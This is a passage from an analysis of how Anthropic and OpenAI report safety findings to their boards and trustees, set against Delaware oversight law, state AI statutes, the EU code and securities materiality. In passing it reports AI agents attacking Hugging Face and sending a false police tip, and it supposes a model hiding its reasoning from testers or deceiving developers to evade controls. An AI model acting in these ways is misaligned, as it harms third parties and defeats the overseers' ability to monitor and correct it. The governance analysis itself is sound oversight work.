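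This was arguably the most important determination Anthropic had ever made under its policy, but the policy did not require anyone to report it separately to the directors. They are entitled to notice of an approved Risk Report, and the August report was only 88 days old on November 10, so the next one was not yet due. The directors may well have known anyway, since a company's board is normally closely involved in a stock market listing. But the timing of the listing was a coincidence, and in a year without one, a threshold crossed in November could have gone unreported to them until the report due in February.

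The LTBT's briefings might have closed this gap for the trustees. Whether they did is not public.

Anthropic based the determination on forecasts, which also makes good reporting harder. Much of its other evidence lags. By the time faster progress shows up in test scores, staff have already done the research that produced it, so acting on forecasts is the cautious choice. But Zinner points out that the filing does not name the future models or give a size or date for the expected speedup. METR had seen some forecasts but could not share them, because Anthropic had redacted them to avoid helping other developers. Directors are in a better position than the public only if managers give them those forecasts. The policy requires evidence about models covered by a Risk Report, and these do not include models that don't exist yet.

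### What the trust is entitled to know

On April 29, 2026, Anthropic made regular briefings of the LTBT a formal requirement and gave the trustees the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The board must be consulted about the reviewers but doesn't approve them.

The briefings cover plans and developments related to Risk Reports, including model training, tests of capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses. This is the broadest promise in the policy, and the only one through which the trustees could routinely learn about a model still in training, weeks before anyone writes a report about it. A conscientious manager could use the briefings to tell the trustees nearly everything they need to know.

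A less conscientious manager could satisfy the same wording by doing very little. Anthropic promises to brief the trust "regularly", which could mean every week or twice a year. It doesn't have to put anything in writing, or to hold a briefing early because of any particular result. If a test goes badly wrong the day after a briefing, Anthropic could wait until the next one to tell the trustees without breaking the policy.

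The trust's older rights to advance notice of certain company actions come from the company's charter, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). These rights are stronger than most of the policy's promises because they apply before the decision. But they cover only actions the company takes, so they don't extend to a surprising test result or a model's sudden improvement during training.

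These two sets of rights also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. According to Sharma, the voting trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' special share can each enforce the trust agreement filed with the listing papers. An outside investor or group of investors can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The briefings come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary. The board must consult the trust before changing that policy but does not need its consent. If the board cut the briefings back, the trustees' best response would be the drastic step of using their power to replace directors.

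### Reports that someone has broken the policy

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to others, including at least one executive who does not work under that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and keep a record. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. Unsubstantiated reports are useful to the board because three about the same team may be stronger evidence of a problem than a single proven one.

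Anthropic says it will "promptly" notify the board if it finds that a report of a breach is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Someone must first finish an investigation and decide that the risk is material, and neither step has a time limit, so an unresolved allegation of grave danger can stay with managers until the next quarterly update. The policy doesn't promise the LTBT either kind of notice.

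When a complaint concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, a rule meant to keep officers from handling complaints about themselves. But Dario and Daniela Amodei are both on the board, so telling either of them would satisfy the wording. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. At OpenAI, Sutskever feared that the chief executive would find out about his complaint. An Anthropic employee with the same fear would want an outside director to receive the complaint, and the policy doesn't guarantee that.

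This channel also covers only breaches of the policy. Staff who see a large, unexpected jump in a model's capabilities have no noncompliance to report if everyone followed the rules. The false tip to the Philadelphia police may not count as noncompliance either, since it is not obvious which part of the policy it broke.

Anthropic's experience supports setting exact deadlines. In 2024 it reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy and disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval. The delay did little harm, but the company could find and admit the lapse because it had promised a specific interval rather than just to test its models "regularly".

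### What OpenAI's directors can ask for

At OpenAI, the clearest right to information comes from the 2025 memorandum with California, which entitles Kolter, as chair of the Safety and Security Committee, to whatever safety information the company's directors receive. This right doesn't itself require managers to report at any particular point, so they control when the information reaches him.

Christiano's appointment met one of Delaware's parallel conditions. Unlike many directors, he has the technical background to recognize a bad answer. But as an observer on the company's board, he hears what managers bring to the meeting, so his presence improves the questions asked there more than it improves the managers' reports.

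The SSC can also ask for more information, as it did with the data requests that Kolter described in court. Managers who want to launch a model have a reason to answer quickly, because the committee can halt the release. They have less reason to do so when the company only uses the model internally, because there is no launch to delay. The committee also has to know that there is something to ask about, and a director who had never heard of the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack could not have requested their logs.

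The simplest improvement would be to send each of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations to the SSC and Altman at the same time, so the committee could see when he rejected one. The new safety requirements OpenAI mentioned in November would also help the directors if OpenAI had to tell the SSC whenever it applied or waived one.

The table sets out the main promises at both companies. The last column shows whether the recipient hears before or after managers decide.

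| What must be reported | To whom | Trigger | How soon | Before or after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report, decisions and internal feedback | Board and LTBT | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | "Promptly" | After |
| Anthropic: Risk Report that leans heavily on comparison with rivals | Board and LTBT, which must both approve | The comparison plays a major role in going ahead | No fixed time | Before |
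| Anthropic: briefings on training, tests, safeguards and risks | LTBT | None | "Regularly" | Either |
| Anthropic: reports of possible breaches of the policy | Board | The calendar | Every quarter | After |
| Anthropic: proven breach with a material safety risk | Board | Anthropic substantiates the report | "Promptly" | After |
| Anthropic: analysis of a significantly riskier internal model | The public | Anthropic determines that the model is riskier | 30 days | After |
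| OpenAI: safety information given to the company's directors | SSC chair | The company's directors receive it | No fixed time | Either |

Apart from the quarterly updates, these arrangements set exact time limits only for informing outsiders, while the people who can stop a model are promised information "promptly" or "regularly". Anthropic gives itself a week to send a Risk Report to external reviewers and 30 days to publish its analysis of a riskier internal model. California's attorney general gets at least 21 days' notice of a change of control at OpenAI.

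## What does the law already require directors to be told?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and Delaware judges have held since 1996 that directors must try to set up a system that brings serious warnings to their attention. Anthropic can't rewrite this duty of oversight, as it often has its Responsible Scaling Policy. The duty is broad but vague, with no deadlines and no list of findings that managers must report. Newer AI statutes set many deadlines, but nearly all are for reporting to regulators. The main exception, in force in California and due to take effect in Illinois in January 2027, requires large labs to share certain staff complaints with their directors every quarter.

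### Where the duty of oversight comes from

Caremark, a healthcare company, paid doctors under consulting and research contracts while those doctors sent it patients, although federal law banned paying for referrals. It pleaded guilty to fraud in 1995 and paid about $250 million. The directors had known about the contracts, but lawyers had advised them that these were legal, and auditors had found no serious weakness in the company's controls. When shareholders sued, Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, thought the case against the directors was weak and approved a settlement under which they paid nothing. His 1996 opinion is famous for adding that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system that gives them timely and accurate information, including about whether the company is obeying the law.

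The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this idea ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious activity by customers who were running an investment fraud. The employees had not told the directors either. The directors won because the bank had compliance staff who reported regularly to the board, and the court would not infer bad faith from a single failure of that system.

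The court described two ways for directors to breach the duty. They can utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026), a law firm's guide for directors, applies both to AI. The court also treated the duty as part of directors' duty of loyalty, so a Delaware company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for breaching it, although it can excuse them for carelessness.

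Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety committees, written risk assessments and channels for staff complaints. A shareholder would therefore struggle to show that either lab has no reporting system. The shareholder would have a more promising argument that directors ignored a warning, but only if a warning had reached them.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

For two decades, suits of this kind usually failed before any evidence came out. But on June 18, 2019, a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court revived one against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, as Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) reports. Listeria bacteria in Blue Bell's products had killed three people. The company recalled everything it sold, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand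 Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty doesn't depend on a stock market listing and applies to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

At this stage of a lawsuit, judges assume that the shareholders' allegations are true. The allegations in *Marchand v. Barnhill* came largely from Blue Bell's board minutes. Managers had received repeated test results showing listeria well before the outbreak became public, but the minutes recorded no discussion of them. The directors had heard some good news about sanitation but none of the bad results. They had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

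The directors replied that Blue Bell had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court did not accept this as evidence that the board itself was monitoring food safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) highlights the court's description of this risk as "mission critical". Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so it could not survive long if its ice cream made people ill.

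The *Boeing* decision of 2021 followed similar reasoning after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Software on the plane could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor. People inside Boeing had raised safety concerns, but the shareholders alleged that the board had no channel for such complaints to reach it. No committee was responsible for airplane safety, and managers' reports to the directors dealt mainly with production and sales. After the first crash, in October 2018, the directors relied on the chief executive's assurances that the plane was safe. They held their first call on the subject more than three weeks after the crash, and attendance was optional. The second crash happened in March 2019.

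Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the shareholders to pursue both arguments, that the directors had no system for monitoring safety and that they had ignored the warning of the first crash. Federal regulators' approval of the plane did not protect the directors. Boeing's insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

For an AI lab, the most useful lesson is that occasional reports chosen by managers don't amount to a reporting system. Blue Bell's directors received such reports, and Anthropic's directors would be in a similar position if managers showed them only Model 2's less worrying scores.

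### Clovis and the number that the board misread

Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market, and its future depended heavily on a lung cancer treatment. The rules of its clinical trial let the company count a response only after a second scan confirmed that the patient's tumor had shrunk. Managers also counted unconfirmed responses and told investors that about 60% of patients had responded. The confirmed rate was about half that. When the company disclosed the problem in 2015, its share price fell by roughly 70% in a day.

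The board's reporting system had given the directors papers showing that the figures included unconfirmed responses. In 2019 Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights therefore rejected the claim that Clovis had no system, but he allowed the claim that the directors had ignored a warning. He noted that they had relevant expertise and should have understood the clinical trial's rules.

Directors of an AI lab could make the same mistake with figures like those METR used to calculate Anthropic's research acceleration. A director with technical training, such as Christiano, would be harder to excuse than one whose career was in finance. A lab that recruits experts to its governing body gets directors who can recognize a warning but who are also easier to blame for missing one.

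### McDonald's and the duty to report upward

The earlier cases concerned directors. In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers, a company's senior executives, also have a duty of oversight. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread harassment, including complaints to a federal agency and a strike by workers, and harassed employees himself.

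Laster reasoned that directors meet only occasionally and can't oversee a company unless its executives pass information to them. Officers must therefore gather information about the areas they run and report serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. The chief executive is responsible for the whole company and other officers mainly for their own departments, though Laster thought an especially alarming warning might oblige an officer to report a problem in another department.

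This duty is the closest Delaware law comes to a general rule that managers must tell directors about danger. At a lab, it would plausibly cover the chief executive, the head of research and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. It would probably not cover a researcher who sees a new ability appear during training, since few researchers are officers. It also sets no deadline, and an officer who honestly misjudged how serious a result was would not be liable, because liability requires bad faith.

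The later ruling in the McDonald's case shows how little directors must do once they learn of a problem. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the harassment problem by hiring consultants, revising policies and eventually firing Fairhurst. The claims against Fairhurst then failed too, because the shareholders no longer had grounds to sue on the company's behalf. Laster's reasoning about officers remains influential, but the company recovered nothing in that case.

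### Dangers that break no law

Delaware judges are strictest when directors knowingly let a company break the law, and much more lenient about business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit claiming that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of the coming mortgage crisis, because the court did not want to hold directors liable for misjudging how much risk to take.

Many AI dangers fall somewhere between the two. If an unreleased model suddenly becomes far better at designing dangerous viruses, but only the lab's own staff use it, the lab has probably broken no law. Anthropic also broke no law just by reaching its threshold for faster AI research. But if a model breaks into another company's computers, that is hacking, which is a crime, although prosecutors would normally have to show that a person intended it.

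Cybersecurity cases are the best guide to how judges would treat such dangers, and they mostly favor directors. In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), about a huge data breach at Marriott, the court said that as cybersecurity laws develop, "corporate governance must evolve". Bafus and colleagues expect that the duty may extend to AI in the same way, particularly where AI is central to a company's business. But the Marriott directors won, because they had received regular briefings on cybersecurity and the shareholders had not shown that the directors knowingly allowed the company to break the law.

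The 2022 *SolarWinds* decision was even more favorable to directors. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software, which as many as 18,000 customers installed. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, and according to the shareholders, those committees told the full board nothing about it for more than two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock considered this poor oversight but not bad faith. He also doubted that the duty covered this kind of business risk when the company itself had broken no law.

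Lawyers for a lab's shareholders would answer that dangerous AI is more like contaminated ice cream than stolen data, because it could kill people and the labs themselves call safety central to their purpose.

That argument has some force, but food and aircraft makers were already subject to detailed safety laws when those cases arose, while frontier labs were subject to almost none until 2026. No Delaware court has yet decided whether directors must monitor a grave AI danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

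### Why these suits rarely succeed

Chancellor Allen called a Caremark claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win, and Jones Day considers that description still accurate after *Marchand*. The main obstacle is proving bad faith. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019), shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not meeting their obligations, not just that they were careless.

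Shareholders also face procedural obstacles. The claim belongs to the company, so before they can question witnesses, they must convince a judge that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue. They usually have little more than minutes and board papers to make that case. The company must also have suffered a loss, so a suit normally comes after the disaster, as it did at Boeing.

The knowledge requirement also creates a bad incentive. Once a board has a reasonable reporting system, a director who never hears about a dangerous result is legally safer than one who hears and does little. Managers who filter bad news protect directors from liability but make them worse at their job. Bafus and colleagues suggest one limit to this, which is that when a company uses AI to detect risks, directors may have to act on evidence that the system is failing to pass warnings on. Anthropic's August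 report disclosed that some internal use of its models goes unmonitored, so its directors can no longer say they didn't know about this gap.

The duty is also a poor fit for the labs' unusual structures. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are not directors, and these cases give them no right to information. The OpenAI Foundation's directors do have duties, but a nonprofit has no shareholders to sue them, so enforcement would mostly depend on state attorneys general.

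### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

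*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text as reproduced in the legislation database AGORA, requires a large developer's safety framework to describe ten subjects. These include how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and its "internal governance practices" for making sure that staff carry out the framework. The law doesn't require those practices to involve the board, so a lab could comply by giving a manager the final decision and describing that arrangement accurately.

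The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement to make these assessments public and made the summaries confidential. State officials may therefore receive regular reports on the dangers of unreleased models that the lab's own directors have no statutory right to see. Since managers already have to write the summary, directors could ask for a copy.

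A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. Stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. The definition also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

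OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face probably didn't qualify unless its agents had deceived the company in that way, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police almost certainly didn't. A lab that told its directors only what this rule required it to tell California would probably not have told them about either of these, the best-known failures of 2026. The rule also doesn't treat a sudden gain in a model's abilities as an incident.

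### The quarterly rule for directors

The provision that requires companies to inform directors is in SB 53's whistleblower protections. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for certain employees to report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors "at least once each quarter", but it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

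Anthropic's promise to give its board quarterly updates on complaints is therefore partly a legal obligation, though the law and the promise cover somewhat different complaints. The exclusion of accused officers and directors also gives some protection to an employee who, like Sutskever, fears that the chief executive will see what he has written, but the law does not forbid the company from showing the accused person the report.

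The rule has several gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may not count. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, but the company doesn't have to send their complaints to the board. An employee must also believe there is a substantial danger or a violation, so reporting that a model is much better than forecast would not be enough.

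A quarter is also a long time for directors to wait. If an OpenAI employee had used the channel on July 1, 2026, to object to the cyber evaluations, the company could have waited to show its directors the complaint until September 30, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public.

The law also doesn't specify that *all* directors must see the reports. A court would probably expect the whole board to receive them, but a manager at Anthropic might argue that telling Dario and Daniela Amodei is enough, because both are officers and directors. The LTBT's trustees get nothing under this rule. OpenAI's Kolter should get the reports indirectly, because he has a separate right to safety information that the company's directors receive.

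Enforcement of the quarterly rule is also weaker. SB 53 allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million for each violation of the rules on frameworks, incidents and reports to the state. That penalty does not cover the quarterly rule, which is in a separate chapter, in California's Labor Code. An employee could try to sue, but one who reported anonymously may be unable to find out whether the directors saw the complaint.

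### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A lab therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion, as Anthropic could under its 30-day promise about riskier internal models.

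The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* otherwise resembles California's law. It requires summaries of internal-use risks, every three months or on a schedule the state accepts, and a framework that covers internal governance. But it has no equivalent of the quarterly rule and doesn't require managers to tell directors anything. The new state office that enforces the act can consider additional reporting requirements, though these would probably concern reports to the office itself.

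Illinois copied California's quarterly rule almost word for word in SB 315 and set deadlines of 72 hours for reporting incidents and 24 hours for reporting imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the whistleblower provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, a year before the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits.

The audits are the main new feature. Illinois is the first state to require them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The California State Assembly's analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law left them out.

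The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the law's requirements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given the responsible senior staff enough power. This report would be very useful to a director because the auditor doesn't work for the managers under review.

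But the act does not specify who inside the company must receive the audit. The auditor gives the report to "the large frontier developer", which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state. Managers could comply without giving the board the full report. Directors would then read the same redacted copy as the public, up to 30 days after managers received the full report. A one-sentence requirement that the auditor deliver the full report to the independent directors would have fixed this.

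### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. The European Commission limits the Code's safety chapter to a small number of providers, and the experts who drafted the chapter assumed there would be only about 5 to 15. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the underlying rules.

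The Code's Commitment 8 comes closer than any of the American statutes to specifying a role for the governing body. It divides responsibility for severe risks into four jobs. Oversight means supervising how the company manages these risks, and a company can satisfy the Code by assigning it to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research. Support and monitoring belong to an executive who doesn't run that work. Assurance means checking whether the whole process is adequate and reporting the result to the board or other independent body. An internal audit team might do this, with outside help where appropriate.

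OpenAI's SSC fits the description of an oversight body, and Anthropic could use its board's safety and risk committee. Separating the executive who builds models from the one who monitors the risks also gives directors a second source of information. If Blue Bell's directors had regularly heard from someone responsible for food safety but not for production, they might have learned about the listeria.

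The assurance role, however, concerns the process more than particular findings. An auditor could truthfully tell a committee in March that the lab tests its models well, and the committee might still not hear about an alarming test result in April. Commitment 8 sets no deadline for reporting such a result.

To recognize a capability jump, directors need a forecast to compare with test results, and another part of the Code would give them one. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and to set points during development at which they will run lighter tests.

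The Code's exact deadlines are for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A company has two days after learning that its model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The table separates the rules that put information before directors from those that inform outsiders.

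| Rule | Information | Who must receive it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware duty of oversight | Serious warnings about central risks | Board | None fixed |
| California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | Certain staff complaints and the company's responses | Officers and directors | Every quarter |
| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Whether the company manages severe risks adequately | Board or another independent body | None fixed |
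| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | State | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| All three state laws | Summaries of risks from internal use | State | Three months, or another schedule |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit, redacted | State and public | 30 days after the company receives it |
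| EU Code | Serious incidents | AI Office | 2 to 15 days |

### Do the AI statutes strengthen the Delaware duty?

AI laws like California's probably require that directors be told about some AI dangers, because they turn those dangers into questions of legal compliance. Suppose a lab's framework requires a test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model extensively, and managers skip it. In 2025 that would have been a broken promise, but it is now illegal in California.

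If a safety employee reports the skipped test through the anonymous channel, the directors should see the complaint within a quarter. If they do nothing, shareholders could argue that they knowingly let the company violate a statute, and would have a dated document to support the claim. Their case would be much stronger than the one against SolarWinds' directors. New York and Illinois both bar private lawsuits based solely on their statutes, but a claim that the directors were disloyal would rest on Delaware law.

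The quarterly rule may therefore matter more because it creates a record than because it informs directors. A director who has received a formal complaint and the company's written response can't easily claim ignorance later.

How much this helps depends on what the lab puts in its framework. The state laws require a lab to follow its framework but let the lab decide most of the content. The lab can also weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise to brief the LTBT that appears only in the policy doesn't become a legal duty. If Anthropic copied that promise into the compliance framework, breaking it could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. That sum is trivial for the company, but directors would also have a clear violation to ask about.

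### Proposals for new duties

The main AI bills before Congress in early December 2026 would do more for regulators than for directors. *The Strongest AI Bills Yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and the main duties the article describes are owed to government.

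The SAFE AI Act could still change what directors ask for. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Directors would then have a financial reason to ask about events like the Hugging Face attack, and they would also want to avoid the embarrassment of knowing less than the evaluators. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the quarterly rule would remain in force.

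In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that lawmakers should amend corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. They see the labs' unusual structures as prone to conflict and would prefer a standard requirement to letting each company design its own structure.

The Blue Bell and Boeing cases support them, since directors in both heard so little partly because they had no responsible committee. A legal requirement would also stop a lab from abolishing its committee when it became inconvenient. But Anthropic and OpenAI already have such committees, and the committees at SolarWinds did little to inform its board. A statute would do more if it also required managers to send the committee particular findings by a fixed date.

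## What can securities law teach about which facts are important enough?

Any rule that makes managers report important findings has to define "important". Since 1976, American securities law has treated a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Judges have applied this test to mergers, cold remedies and oil storage, and Anthropic's managers have had to apply it to AI since the company began selling shares to the public. The test is a good starting point for reports to directors, but it needs one large change, because an investor can safely ignore dangers to other people.

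### The reasonable investor

In 1969 TSC Industries asked its shareholders to approve a sale to National Industries, which already owned 34% of the company. National was paying partly in warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The document sent to shareholders cited an investment bank's opinion that the terms were fair and the premium substantial. It left out the bank's view that the warrants, then trading at $5.25, were worth about $3.50 each. An appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%.

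The appeals court held that the omission was material because a shareholder "might" have considered it important. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected that standard as too low. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder "would" consider the fact important. Disclosing the fact need not have changed anyone's vote, but it would have had to significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The justices left the question of the warrants for trial because the premium may have been substantial even at $3.50.

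Marshall worried that, under the lower standard, managers who feared being sued over every omission would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". A lab could easily overwhelm its directors in the same way. Separate notices for each of the 141,006 times that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access would have been useless to directors, but a single notice giving the total would have alarmed them. Marshall also wrote that doubts about a fact's importance should be resolved in shareholders' favor, partly because managers control what the document contains. Managers also write most of what a lab's directors read, so the same reasoning favors reporting a finding whose importance is in doubt.

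The "total mix" depends on what the directors already know, such as the lab's forecast for a test, so staff can't judge whether a result is material without knowing what the directors have heard.

### Weighing a small chance of a large loss

Basic Inc. publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was discussing a merger, when in fact it was. Shareholders who had sold before the deal sued. The company argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected that cutoff. It held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on weighing the event's probability against its magnitude.

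Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion discovers a flaw in its main model, and staff see a 5% chance that the flaw will cut the company's value by 40%. The expected loss is 5% × 40% = 2% of the company's value, or $30 billion. Judges have set no percentage at which a loss becomes material, but $30 billion is nearly twice Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion. A cautious investor would also care about the worst case, a loss of $600 billion. An engineer might describe the same flaw as "95% likely to be fine" and see no reason to mention it.

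Suppose testers find that an unreleased model gives real help in making a dangerous virus. Staff put the chance of a resulting disaster at 1 in 1,000. The disaster would kill 10,000 people and cost the company a tenth of its value. The expected number of deaths is 10. The expected loss for investors is 0.1% × 10% = 0.01% of the company's value, or $150 million, which is less than a cent on an $83 share. A reasonable investor could ignore the testers' finding, so managers would not have to treat it as material under the financial test.

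These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two kinds of harm is real, and it widens as the danger grows because shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, however many people die. Insurance doesn't close the gap. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

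### Evidence that isn't statistically significant

Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its revenue, according to Mondaq. Doctors had told the company that some users lost their sense of smell. Matrixx issued a press release suggesting that studies had ruled this out, but it had not conducted any, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. When investors sued, Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material.

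In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that evidence can be material without being statistically significant. Doctors and regulators often act on such evidence, so reasonable investors may too. According to the National Law Review, the Court told judges to look at the source, content and context of the reports. Not every complaint is material, however. In her paper *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, Brecher stresses that investors must show "something more" than the existence of some reports, and she complains in her subtitle that the decision threw companies "off the scent" of a definition.

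The decision suits AI testing because the most worrying behavior is often rare. Suppose a new model hides its reasoning in 3 of 200 test runs and the previous model did so in none of 200. If both models were equally prone to hiding their reasoning, all three cases would fall among the new model's runs about one time in eight, so the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard of one in twenty. A director deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would still want to know about the three cases, especially if they occurred during the riskiest tasks.

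The Court objected to cutoffs that excuse silence. A lab can still require a report whenever a score passes a certain level, as long as staff don't assume a result is unimportant just because it scores below that level.

### When a company may stay silent

A company doesn't have to announce every material fact, and it may have reasons not to, such as negotiating a deal or protecting a trade secret. In general, it must disclose a fact only when a specific rule requires it or when silence would make its other statements misleading. Nasdaq's rules call for prompt disclosure of material news, but they let a company wait if it has a legitimate reason and can keep the news confidential.

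The Supreme Court further limited investors' remedies in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored oil products. In 2016 the United Nations adopted a limit on sulfur in shipping fuel, which threatened demand for one of those products. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell about 41%. Investors argued that a regulation on known business trends had required the company to warn them.

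The justices held unanimously that even if it had, investors can't sue over a pure omission under the anti-fraud rule's main clause, which these investors had relied on, but can sue over a half-truth. In the opinion's example, a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb points out that the Court did not settle when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth.

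It can be hard to judge whether a statement is a half-truth. Anthropic, for example, used the phrase "less than a factor of 2" for a research speedup that METR put at 1.97. If Anthropic had published nothing about the speedup, there would have been no statement to judge.

That result is tolerable for investors, who can sell their shares or demand a lower price for shares in a secretive company. It would be dangerous for directors, because silence was the main problem in OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT and the India test. The usual reasons for keeping a fact from the public also don't apply to directors, who must keep the company's information confidential. Managers should therefore assume that a material finding must go to the directors, even when there is good reason to keep it from everyone else.

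### Getting facts to the people who decide

A definition of importance helps only if the person who has the fact applies it. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring public companies to maintain disclosure controls. These are procedures for recording information the company may have to disclose and passing it to senior managers in time for them to decide whether to disclose it. The chief executive and chief financial officer must regularly evaluate the procedures and certify that they have done so.

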